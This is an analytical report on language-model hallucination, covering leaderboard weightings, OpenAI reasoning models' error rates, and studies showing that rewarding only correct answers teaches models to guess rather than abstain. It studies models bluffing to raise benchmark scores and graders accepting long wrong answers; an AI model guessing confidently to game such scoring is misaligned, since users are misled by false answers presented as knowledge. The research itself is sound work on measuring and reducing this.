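Against a larger gap, the component does little. Claude Fable 5.1 was ten points behind Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), and would still have been more than six points behind if it had never given a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience. (The headline of the same article calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Gemini 4 Argon's rate was lower, at 4 percent.)

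The index can fail to reward a model for learning new facts, because learning them can raise its hallucination rate. If GPT-5.5, starting from its April results, learned the answers to 3 in every 100 questions, all of which it used to abstain on, its accuracy would rise from 57 to 60 percent. That would add 0.3 index points at the current weights. But its hallucination rate would rise from 86 to 92.5 percent, because it would give wrong answers to 37 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, instead of 37 of 43. This would cancel the 0.3-point gain, so its index score would stay the same even though it answered more questions correctly and gave no more wrong answers.

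This happens because the index has given accuracy twice the weight of non-hallucination since version 4.1. With those weights, turning an abstention into a right answer no longer raises the score once the hallucination rate reaches twice the share of questions that the model does not answer correctly. In its September results, Fable 5.1 did not answer 32.8 percent of the questions correctly, and its hallucination rate of 72.6 percent was above the resulting threshold of 65.6 percent. A developer could still raise such a model's index score by correcting its wrong answers or by making it abstain more.

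Claude Opus 5 shows a milder form of the same effect. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50 percent. Under the index weights at the time, the gain in accuracy added 0.56 index points and the rise in hallucination rate subtracted 0.56. Opus 5's net score was about 3 points higher because it gave 7 more right answers per 100 questions and only about 4 more wrong ones.

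### The weight at which Gemini 4 Argon would overtake Claude Opus 5.5

When version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index launched, Argon scored 50 and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Argon gave between 2 and 4 wrong answers per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience, and Opus gave about 18. How much would hallucination have to count for Argon to score higher than Opus?

Write R for a model's average on everything except non-hallucination, N for its non-hallucination score (100 minus the hallucination rate) and w for the weight of N. Then

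index = (1 − w) × R + w × N.

In version 5.0, w is 0.05. Opus has an N of about 50 and an index score of 58, so its R is (58 − 2.5) / 0.95, or 58.4. Argon has an N of 96 and an index score of 50, so its R is (50 − 4.8) / 0.95, or 47.6. As w increases, the other components shrink in proportion and keep their weights relative to one another. The two models draw level when

(1 − w) × 10.8 = w × 46,

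which makes w about 0.19.

| Weight of non-hallucination | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.4 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| 5% (version 5.0) | 58.0 | 50.0 | 59.0 |
| 10% | 57.6 | 52.4 | 60.6 |
| 19% | 56.8 | 56.8 | 63.4 |
| 25% | 56.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 |

So the weight would have to be nearly four times what it is now, and larger than that of any single evaluation in version 5.0. This result is approximate, because Artificial Analysis rounds index scores to whole numbers, and that alone could put the required weight anywhere from 17.5 to 20.5 percent. The estimate of Opus' hallucination rate matters less. If that rate were 53 percent, Argon would draw level at a weight of about 18 percent.

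The calculation also assumes that only the weight of non-hallucination goes up. If Artificial Analysis gave more weight to AA-Omniscience as a whole and kept two thirds of it for accuracy, Argon would gain little. It was not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't have been above 49 percent, well below Opus's. The test would have to make up at least about 70 percent of the index before Argon drew level. Argon is therefore worth considering for a user who wants a model that seldom misleads, but not for one who cares equally about how much it knows.

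A heavier weight on non-hallucination would not have made Argon the leader for long, as the table's last column shows. Carbon hallucinated only a little more than Argon and scored nine points higher on the index, so Argon would pass it only if non-hallucination made up at least about 58 percent of the total.

### Changes of test, grader and effort

Changes in the choice of tests have shifted more ranking positions than changes in the weight on hallucination. Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2. A few days later, on version 4.3, the two tied at 53. On version 5.0, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored 49. Non-hallucination had a weight of 5 percent in all three versions, so its weight can't explain the new eight-point gap.

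The change of tests probably explains much of Fable 5.1's fall behind Astra. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis added a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, on which Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 59 percent to 52. Version 5.0 then dropped SciCode, one of the tests on which Fable 5.1 did better, and GDPval-AA, on which it had the highest rating measured up to September. It added Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Astra came first. Artificial Analysis had reasons for these changes unrelated to either company, such as a preference for private tests and harder tasks. Still, anyone who bought Fable 5.1 in early September because it ranked first would have seen it fall well behind Astra by the end of October, though neither model had changed.

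Similarly, Argon and Astra both scored 53 at the end of September, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Four weeks later, Argon was seven points behind Astra, although it had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the new edition of AA-Omniscience.

Scores from different versions therefore can't be compared, even for one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 in April, 46 on version 4.1 in June, and 30 by the end of September. For this reason, Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model architectures, stores the scores for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately. He adds that a difference in score can't show which part of a model's design or training caused it.

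Changing the grader can change a model's score as much as a large cut in hallucination. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the grader of AA-Omniscience. Most models moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than a model would gain by cutting its hallucination rate from 92 to 51 percent. The firm chose the new grader for its agreement with human judgement, so the later scores are probably better.

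The effort setting makes a larger difference than any of these. Artificial Analysis reports that on version 5.0, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost about a tenth as much per task. A company that chooses Opus because it ranks first, but runs it at the lowest setting to save money, is using a model that scores 15 points below Argon's published result.

### Standings in November 2026

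Carbon held first place for only a few weeks. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis then announced that OpenAI had the second-ranked model after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. On 18 November, it announced that Google's new Gemini 4 Neon had scored slightly above Carbon.

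Fable 5.2 led Carbon by six points, and the entire non-hallucination component is worth only five. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11 percent already earned it about 4.5 of those five points. Google would have raised Carbon's score by only about half a point if it had eliminated the remaining hallucinations on AA-Omniscience.

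## OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini: better reasoning and more false claims about people

The gap between capability and reliability became widely known in April 2025, seven months before Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience. OpenAI had just released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. In the company's own tests, reported in its *o3 and o4 mini system card*, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on questions about people, and o4-mini hallucinated three times as often as o1.

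OpenAI described o3 and o4-mini as state of the art in reasoning and very good at complex mathematics, coding and science. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimated that o3 completes tasks about 1 hour 30 minutes long half the time, and that o4-mini does the same for tasks about 1 hour 15 minutes long. Both lengths were greater than METR had projected from earlier trends. Although o4-mini did worst on questions about people, it was better than o3 at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in tests by the security firm Pattern Labs, with an average success rate of 34 percent against 29 percent.

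PersonQA, the test behind the hallucination figures, consists of questions and publicly available facts about people. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, couldn't find any more details about it and wasn't sure that the rise from 16 to 33 percent deserved "dozens of headlines". OpenAI defines the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. If it is a share of all questions, we can calculate the rest of this table from the two published figures for each model.

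| Per 100 PersonQA questions | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (published accuracy) | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Incorrect (published hallucination rate) | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Neither | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| Error among attempts | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Net score | 31 | 26 | −12 |
| Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it | 30% | 80% | 75% |

If OpenAI's figure is instead a share of attempted questions, o1 gave about 9 wrong answers per 100 questions and o3 about 29, which makes the increase larger. Either way, o3 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than o1. By the table's figures, a user is better off with o3 only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the benefit of a right one.

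There are three possible explanations. Longer answers may contain more errors, training that rewards only correct answers may teach a model to guess, or reasoning itself may make a model hallucinate.

### More answers, and a larger share of them wrong

OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more accurate and more inaccurate ones. The PersonQA results are consistent with this partial explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 92 and o1 attempted 63. The 29 extra attempts came with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

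But a larger share of o3's answers were also wrong. If o3 had answered more questions at o1's error rate, it would have given about 23 wrong answers per 100 questions, not 33. It also got more questions right than o1, so the higher error rate doesn't imply less knowledge. The most likely explanation is that o1 declined the questions where its confidence was lowest, and that o3 answered many of these and got more than half of them wrong.

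The results on OpenAI's SimpleQA test fit this reading. OpenAI calls the effect minor on this test, where o3 got 49 percent of questions right and 51 percent wrong, compared with 47 and 44 percent for o1. But o1 had left only 9 percent unanswered, so o3 had little room to answer more. By answering every question, o3 gave 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per 100 questions than o1.

OpenAI doesn't explain why o3 attempts questions that o1 declined, and says more research is needed. It seems unlikely that o3 is less cautious about personal information in general, because it was slightly better than o1 at avoiding unsafe responses in OpenAI's separate tests with requests for sensitive personal data.

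OpenAI attributes o4-mini's PersonQA results to its size, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Limited knowledge explains why o4-mini got only 36 percent of the questions right, but not why it got 48 percent wrong, since a model that lacks a fact can decline to answer. OpenAI's earlier small reasoning model, o3-mini, had a PersonQA hallucination rate of 14.8 percent.

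Longer answers can't be the whole explanation either. If each statement is equally reliable, an answer with forty statements will usually contain more errors than one with ten, but the share of false statements should stay the same. Length could still have contributed if OpenAI's grader marks a whole answer as a hallucination when any part of it is false. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it does.

### How rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention

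The extra attempts may come from how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to a problem many times, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. OpenAI says it trained o3 and o4-mini with large-scale reinforcement learning but doesn't describe the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward as 1 for a final answer that matches the reference answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

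Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem it rarely solves. One is correct, five are wrong and two say "I don't know".

1. A checker gives the correct response 1 and the other seven 0, so the average reward is 1/8.
2. The training algorithm compares each response with that average. The correct response is 7/8 above it, and each of the other seven is 1/8 below.
3. Training makes responses above the average more likely and responses below it less likely. Taken together, the six attempts are 2/8 above the average and the two abstentions are 2/8 below.
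4. Over many such problems, the model learns to attempt more and abstain less, even though most of its attempts were wrong.

This outlines GRPO, the algorithm that Damani and colleagues adapted. Other algorithms estimate the expected reward differently, but an abstention still earns the lowest possible reward.

On a problem the model never solves, all eight responses earn 0, so none is above or below the average and training on that problem doesn't change the model. The reward therefore doesn't directly train a model to invent a birthday it has no chance of recalling. If training causes this habit, it must carry over from problems where guessing sometimes works, and experiments would need to test whether it does.

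### Experiments that change the reward

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models, three of Alibaba's Qwen models and one Llama model, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They rewarded only correct answers, although every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer.

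In one example, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem says that the integers start at 1. Without that condition, the erased number could have many different values, but a model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 percent of the unanswerable mathematics questions in one test set before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other three models declined 1 percent or less after training. The habit of guessing therefore carried over to questions that have no answer.

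Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for declining them. On the same test set, the three larger models declined between 79 and 85 percent of the questions, but the smallest declined only 4 percent. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by five points or less, though the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 contest problems. Accuracy fell further when half of the training problems were unanswerable, with Qwen2.5-7B's average dropping from about 55 to 45 percent.

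The models reasoned before answering in both versions, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference. The versions differed in their problems and in which behaviour earned a reward.

Shi and colleagues also claim that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B declined 94 percent of 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are located, up from 1 percent with standard training. This is limited evidence for the claim, because a model that had learned to decline almost any factual question would have scored just as well. The five tests with answerable questions wouldn't have revealed this, since they were all about mathematics or closely related subjects.

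Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer with 10 percent confidence earns −0.01. If the chance of being right is p, the model does best by stating q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model still has reason to give its most likely answer and can't gain by choosing one it knows to be wrong.

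They trained one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs for two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

| | Before training | Correct-answer reward | Calibration reward |
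|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one point and reduced calibration error by more than 90%. The correct-answer reward also improved calibration there, mainly because the model was right more often. On the other six tests, including SimpleQA, the correct-answer reward worsened calibration without noticeably improving accuracy.

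Damani and colleagues also found that the improvement came much more from the reward than from the extra text in which the model considers its uncertainty. Prompting the model trained on correct answers to write such an analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the other model to skip the analysis raised its error only from 0.03 to 0.09.

The comparison is a little unfair to the model trained with the correct-answer reward, because only the other model practised stating its confidence during training. The experiment also didn't measure abstention, and even a well-calibrated model can guess instead of declining to answer. A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large.

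*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests a more direct remedy, which is to reward models for saying "I don't know". If that answer earns 0.3, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model gains by attempting a question only when its chance of being right is above 30 percent. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models. *KARL* (2026), another proposal for training models to abstain, treats the harm from rewarding correct answers as established, based on earlier experiments.

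Of the three explanations, the reward has the best support, because these researchers changed what training rewarded and the models' behaviour changed as a result. Applying this result to o3 is still an inference, because the models in the two 2025 experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and frontier developers train on far more than mathematics or one set of questions.

### Reasoning models compared with the models they came from

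The effect of the reward can also be small. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions about unsolved problems and questions with false premises or missing information. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. The main measure, abstention recall, is how often a model abstains when it should. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

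| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, a reasoning version of it | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, a reasoning version of it | 81% | 46% |
| Tülu 3 70B before reinforcement learning | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 70B after | 79% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 8B before reinforcement learning | 74% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 8B after | 75% | 51% |
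| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24 percent on average. The table shows that this figure is in percentage points, the average of drops of 28 and 20. They suspect that rewarding correct answers caused the decline, but their largest drops are poor evidence for that because they came from s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill. Both models learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own. They may have picked up a habit that reinforcement learning had created in the stronger model, but this comparison can't confirm it.

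Tülu 3 allows a cleaner test because it is a series of open models with published versions from each stage of training. Its final stage rewarded correct mathematics and following instructions exactly, and it lowered abstention recall by only one or two points. That drop fits the reward explanation but is much smaller than the near-total loss that Shi and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues trained on mathematics alone and counted only an exact "I don't know" as declining, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues also accepted a caveat or a request for more information. Both differences could contribute to the gap.

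Reasoning models often detect a problem with a question but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the models' written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that these models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. These findings suggest that much of the failure occurs between doubt and abstention, a step that training could target. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, both reasoning and ordinary models also abstained more when a system prompt told them when to do so.

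Results from other comparisons differ on whether reasoning models hallucinate more. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, and found much more hallucination in the reasoning models on three benchmarks. In 200 answers the researchers examined by hand, most errors came from incorrect reasoning steps.

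*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that the answer depends on how the models are trained. Hallucination generally fell when a model first learned from worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning, but rose when it had only one of those stages. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes 12 pairs of models. All four models with both stages improved on both factual tests, while the three with reinforcement learning alone got worse on TriviaQA, a trivia test. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, still treats the effect of combining both stages as disputed.

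Models with complete pipelines hallucinated less, which is evidence against a general rule that reasoning causes hallucination. The comparisons can't show what made these models better, because the data, the reward and the training method change together from one model to the next, as the October 2026 review points out. OpenAI's own models also count against a general rule, since o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models and had the lowest PersonQA hallucination rates of the four.

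### Longer reasoning within one model

To compare amounts of reasoning without differences in training, Kirichenko and colleagues used a single model, s1.1, and stopped its reasoning at different points, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Accuracy rose with more reasoning, but abstention recall got worse on one set of mathematics problems and didn't improve on another.

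For OpenAI's o1, abstention did not decline steadily as reasoning effort increased. On science questions with missing information, its abstention recall was 63 percent at low effort, 78 percent at medium and 60 percent at high. On two mathematics sets, its scores at the three settings were within three points of one another.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested recall of facts, which is separate from noticing that a question has no answer. It varied how long models reasoned on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. Longer reasoning didn't reduce hallucinations in any of the models, and it increased them in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy also rose, the same combination OpenAI saw in o3.

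Two studies suggest why both can rise. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning lets a model recall simple facts that it almost never produces when it answers directly. One way it does this is by writing down related facts that lead it to the answer. But if it invents one of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be false. Gekhman and colleagues could raise accuracy by favouring reasoning without invented facts.

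The October 2026 review cautions that in evidence of this kind, where researchers only observe invented facts and don't insert them, a hard question may cause both the invention and the wrong answer.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly and facts it never stored. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts, but only 5 to 15 percent of those never stored. A model's training determines whether it guesses or abstains on the rest.

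Current training may also prepare models poorly for recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by a little over one point on two sets of factual questions. The same instruction didn't help with mathematics, probably because the models already reason well there by default.

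Changes in reasoning effort have made little difference on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5's accuracy as 37.4 percent at low effort and 38.9 percent at medium, and GPT-5.5's as 56 percent at high and 57 percent at xhigh. Accuracy alone doesn't measure whether a model also guessed more, but GPT-6 Astra's net score didn't improve with more reasoning. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it as 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh.

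## o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA: how accuracy scoring rewards guessing

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. Their accuracy was nearly the same, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The first three rows of the table are the published figures, and the other three are calculated from them.

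| Per 100 SimpleQA questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 |
| Incorrect | 75 | 26 |
| Not attempted | 1 | 52 |
| Error among attempts | 76% | 54% |
| Net score | −51 | −4 |
| Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it | 99% | 33% |

Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than GPT-5-thinking-mini, and got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini higher. But if models earned one point for each right answer and lost more than about 0.04 points for each wrong one, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score higher.

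Kalai and colleagues use o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini to argue that hallucination persists partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. They first made the argument in a preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version online on 22 April 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The revised version keeps the theory and the survey of benchmarks, and adds experiments in which models are told how a wrong answer will affect the score. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in an explanation that partly blames benchmarks.

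### What the two models knew

The *Nature* version includes a new test of the pair, in which Kalai and colleagues asked the SimpleQA questions twice. The first time they gave no instructions about scoring. The second time they told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. (They call the newer model GPT-5-mini.)

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
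|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instructions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instructions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The figures without instructions differ by several points from OpenAI's, perhaps because Kalai and colleagues ran the models through an outside service with its default settings. o4-mini still has the higher accuracy, but when both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini leads by a small but statistically significant margin. So GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining, not from having less factual knowledge.

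When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions out of 100 and got about 6 more right. These extra answers were correct roughly 9 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the questions it had chosen to answer. It had mostly abstained on questions it was unlikely to get right, so something in the model tracked that likelihood. Judged by the net score, it still answered too readily even without the instruction, since more of its answers were wrong than right.

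Both models have low accuracy on SimpleQA partly because Wei and colleagues at OpenAI looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong when they built the test. They also required each question to have a single indisputable answer. They wanted to know whether models "know what they know", and described the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about.

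*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reported wrong labels, redundant questions and an uneven choice of topics in the original test. A wrong label can cause a correct answer from either model to be marked wrong, so labeling mistakes can't account for the 49-point gap between the two models' error rates.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and suggests that reasoning may have helped them identify questions they couldn't answer. However, o4-mini also reasons before it answers, and it attempted almost every question.

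### Why imitating true text can produce false statements

The first half of the theory concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text by predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that imitates this text well will still write false statements, even if the text contains no errors. They show this by linking writing to the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

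1. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. A pretrained model gives every text some probability of being its output, and its error rate is the total probability of the texts in E.
2. Build a sorting test. Half its items come from the training text and are valid, and half are errors picked at random from E.
3. Use the model as the sorter. It passes an item as valid if its probability of writing that item is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
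4. Compare the model's error rate with the share of items it sorts wrongly.

The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the test. An error that the model wrongly accepts as valid has a probability above 1/|E| of appearing in the model's own writing but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate in sorting. The two terms at the end account for the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid text.

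For a birthday, |V|/|E| is only about half a percentage point, because there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The other term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's texts pass the sorting rule and how often the training texts do. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could fit its training text better just by scaling the probabilities of texts that pass the rule up or down.

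A model that sorts 30 percent of the items wrongly should therefore write errors at least 60 percent of the time, less the two small terms. If there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, sorting is a coin toss and the bound approaches 100 percent. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns.

A model can avoid the bound by imitating its training text badly. One that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output looks nothing like that text, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues use this to reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The bound holds for pretrained models, and later training can move a model away from it.

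#### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues derive the 20 percent bound mentioned in the first section from an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch. By Turing's estimate, the next butterfly has about a 20 percent chance of belonging to a species not yet caught. Similarly, the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text is an estimate of the chance that the next birthday is missing from it.

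The theorem for birthdays, which holds with at least 99 percent probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing only once and N is the number of examples. The third term can be large. With s at 20 percent and a million examples, the bound is only about 8 percent, even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples it is 18 percent. So the simple version of the rule, "at least 20 percent", is a good approximation only for very large training sets. The bound can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm with an error rate of about s.

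The theorem assumes that facts are random and independent of one another, and it covers only one cause of hallucination. It is consistent with models rarely getting a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. But it doesn't explain why models are notorious for inventing the titles of books and research papers, which also tend to appear many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model causes these errors, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

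The theory predicts that both o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini will lack many facts after pretraining, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. How a model responds when it lacks a fact depends on its later training, and the second half of the argument is about what developers reward during that training.

### Scoring under which a guess always pays

When only correct answers earn a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and an abstention earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better whenever p is above zero.

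A model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 people it knows nothing about will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. If the test gives one point for each correct answer and no penalty for wrong ones, that model will score about 10 points higher than a model that admits it doesn't know.

The ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed come from four well-known leaderboards: Stanford's HELM Capabilities, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

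| What decides the score | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Match with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), HLE | None |
| A program that checks whether the response follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Software tests | SWE-bench | None |
| A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Some |

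On WildBench, "I don't know" may count as unhelpful and score 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. Several other benchmarks use language models to compare answers. These graders sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

HLE also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, which was above 70 percent for most models. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0 percent confidence each time.

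The survey is small, and Kalai and colleagues chose the leaderboards in June 2025. They mention exceptions, such as BBQ, a social-bias test on another HELM leaderboard in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer.

### From a penalty to a confidence threshold

Now deduct k points for a wrong answer. A guess earns p − k(1 − p) on average, and abstaining still earns 0, so guessing pays only when

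p > k / (1 + k).

To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence threshold t, set k / (1 + k) equal to t and solve for k, which gives

k = t / (1 − t).

One SimpleQA question asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A hypothetical model's best answer has an 80 percent chance of being right.

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty k | Average score for answering | Better choice |
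|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Abstain |

(The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct figure, 3.)

The net score on AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, so a model gets the best expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. The half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues have considered would lower that threshold to one third. Kalai and colleagues say a 50 percent threshold is arguably better than the usual 0 but doesn't suit every use, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator.

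The *Nature* version mostly describes the same rule differently. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores t. If t is 0.75, the model in the example would average 0.8 by answering and 0.75 by abstaining, so it should again answer. Kalai and colleagues find these incentives easier to understand than a penalty.

India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, has penalized wrong answers, as did the American SAT in earlier years. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric, and that mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench should adopt this approach instead of leaving it to separate hallucination tests. If a test doesn't disclose its penalty, a model that guesses less can score lower than one that guesses more only because its behavior suits a different penalty. If the prompt states the penalty,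 a single model can do best whatever the penalty is.

By this standard, AA-Omniscience is only partly open. Its prompt states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer but not how much better, so a model can't determine whether to answer when it is 40 percent confident or only when it is 90 percent confident.

### Four frontier models told the penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a change in scoring would make a simple method for reducing hallucination worth adopting. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In this method, the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains.

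| Points per 100 questions | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rule not stated | 71 | 49 | 49 | 37 |
| The same, with the agreement check | 61 | 42 | 36 | 34 |
| Net score, rule not stated | 43 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| The same, with the agreement check | 52 | 28 | 21 | 14 |
| Net score, penalty of 1 stated | 46 | 18 | 22 | 14 |
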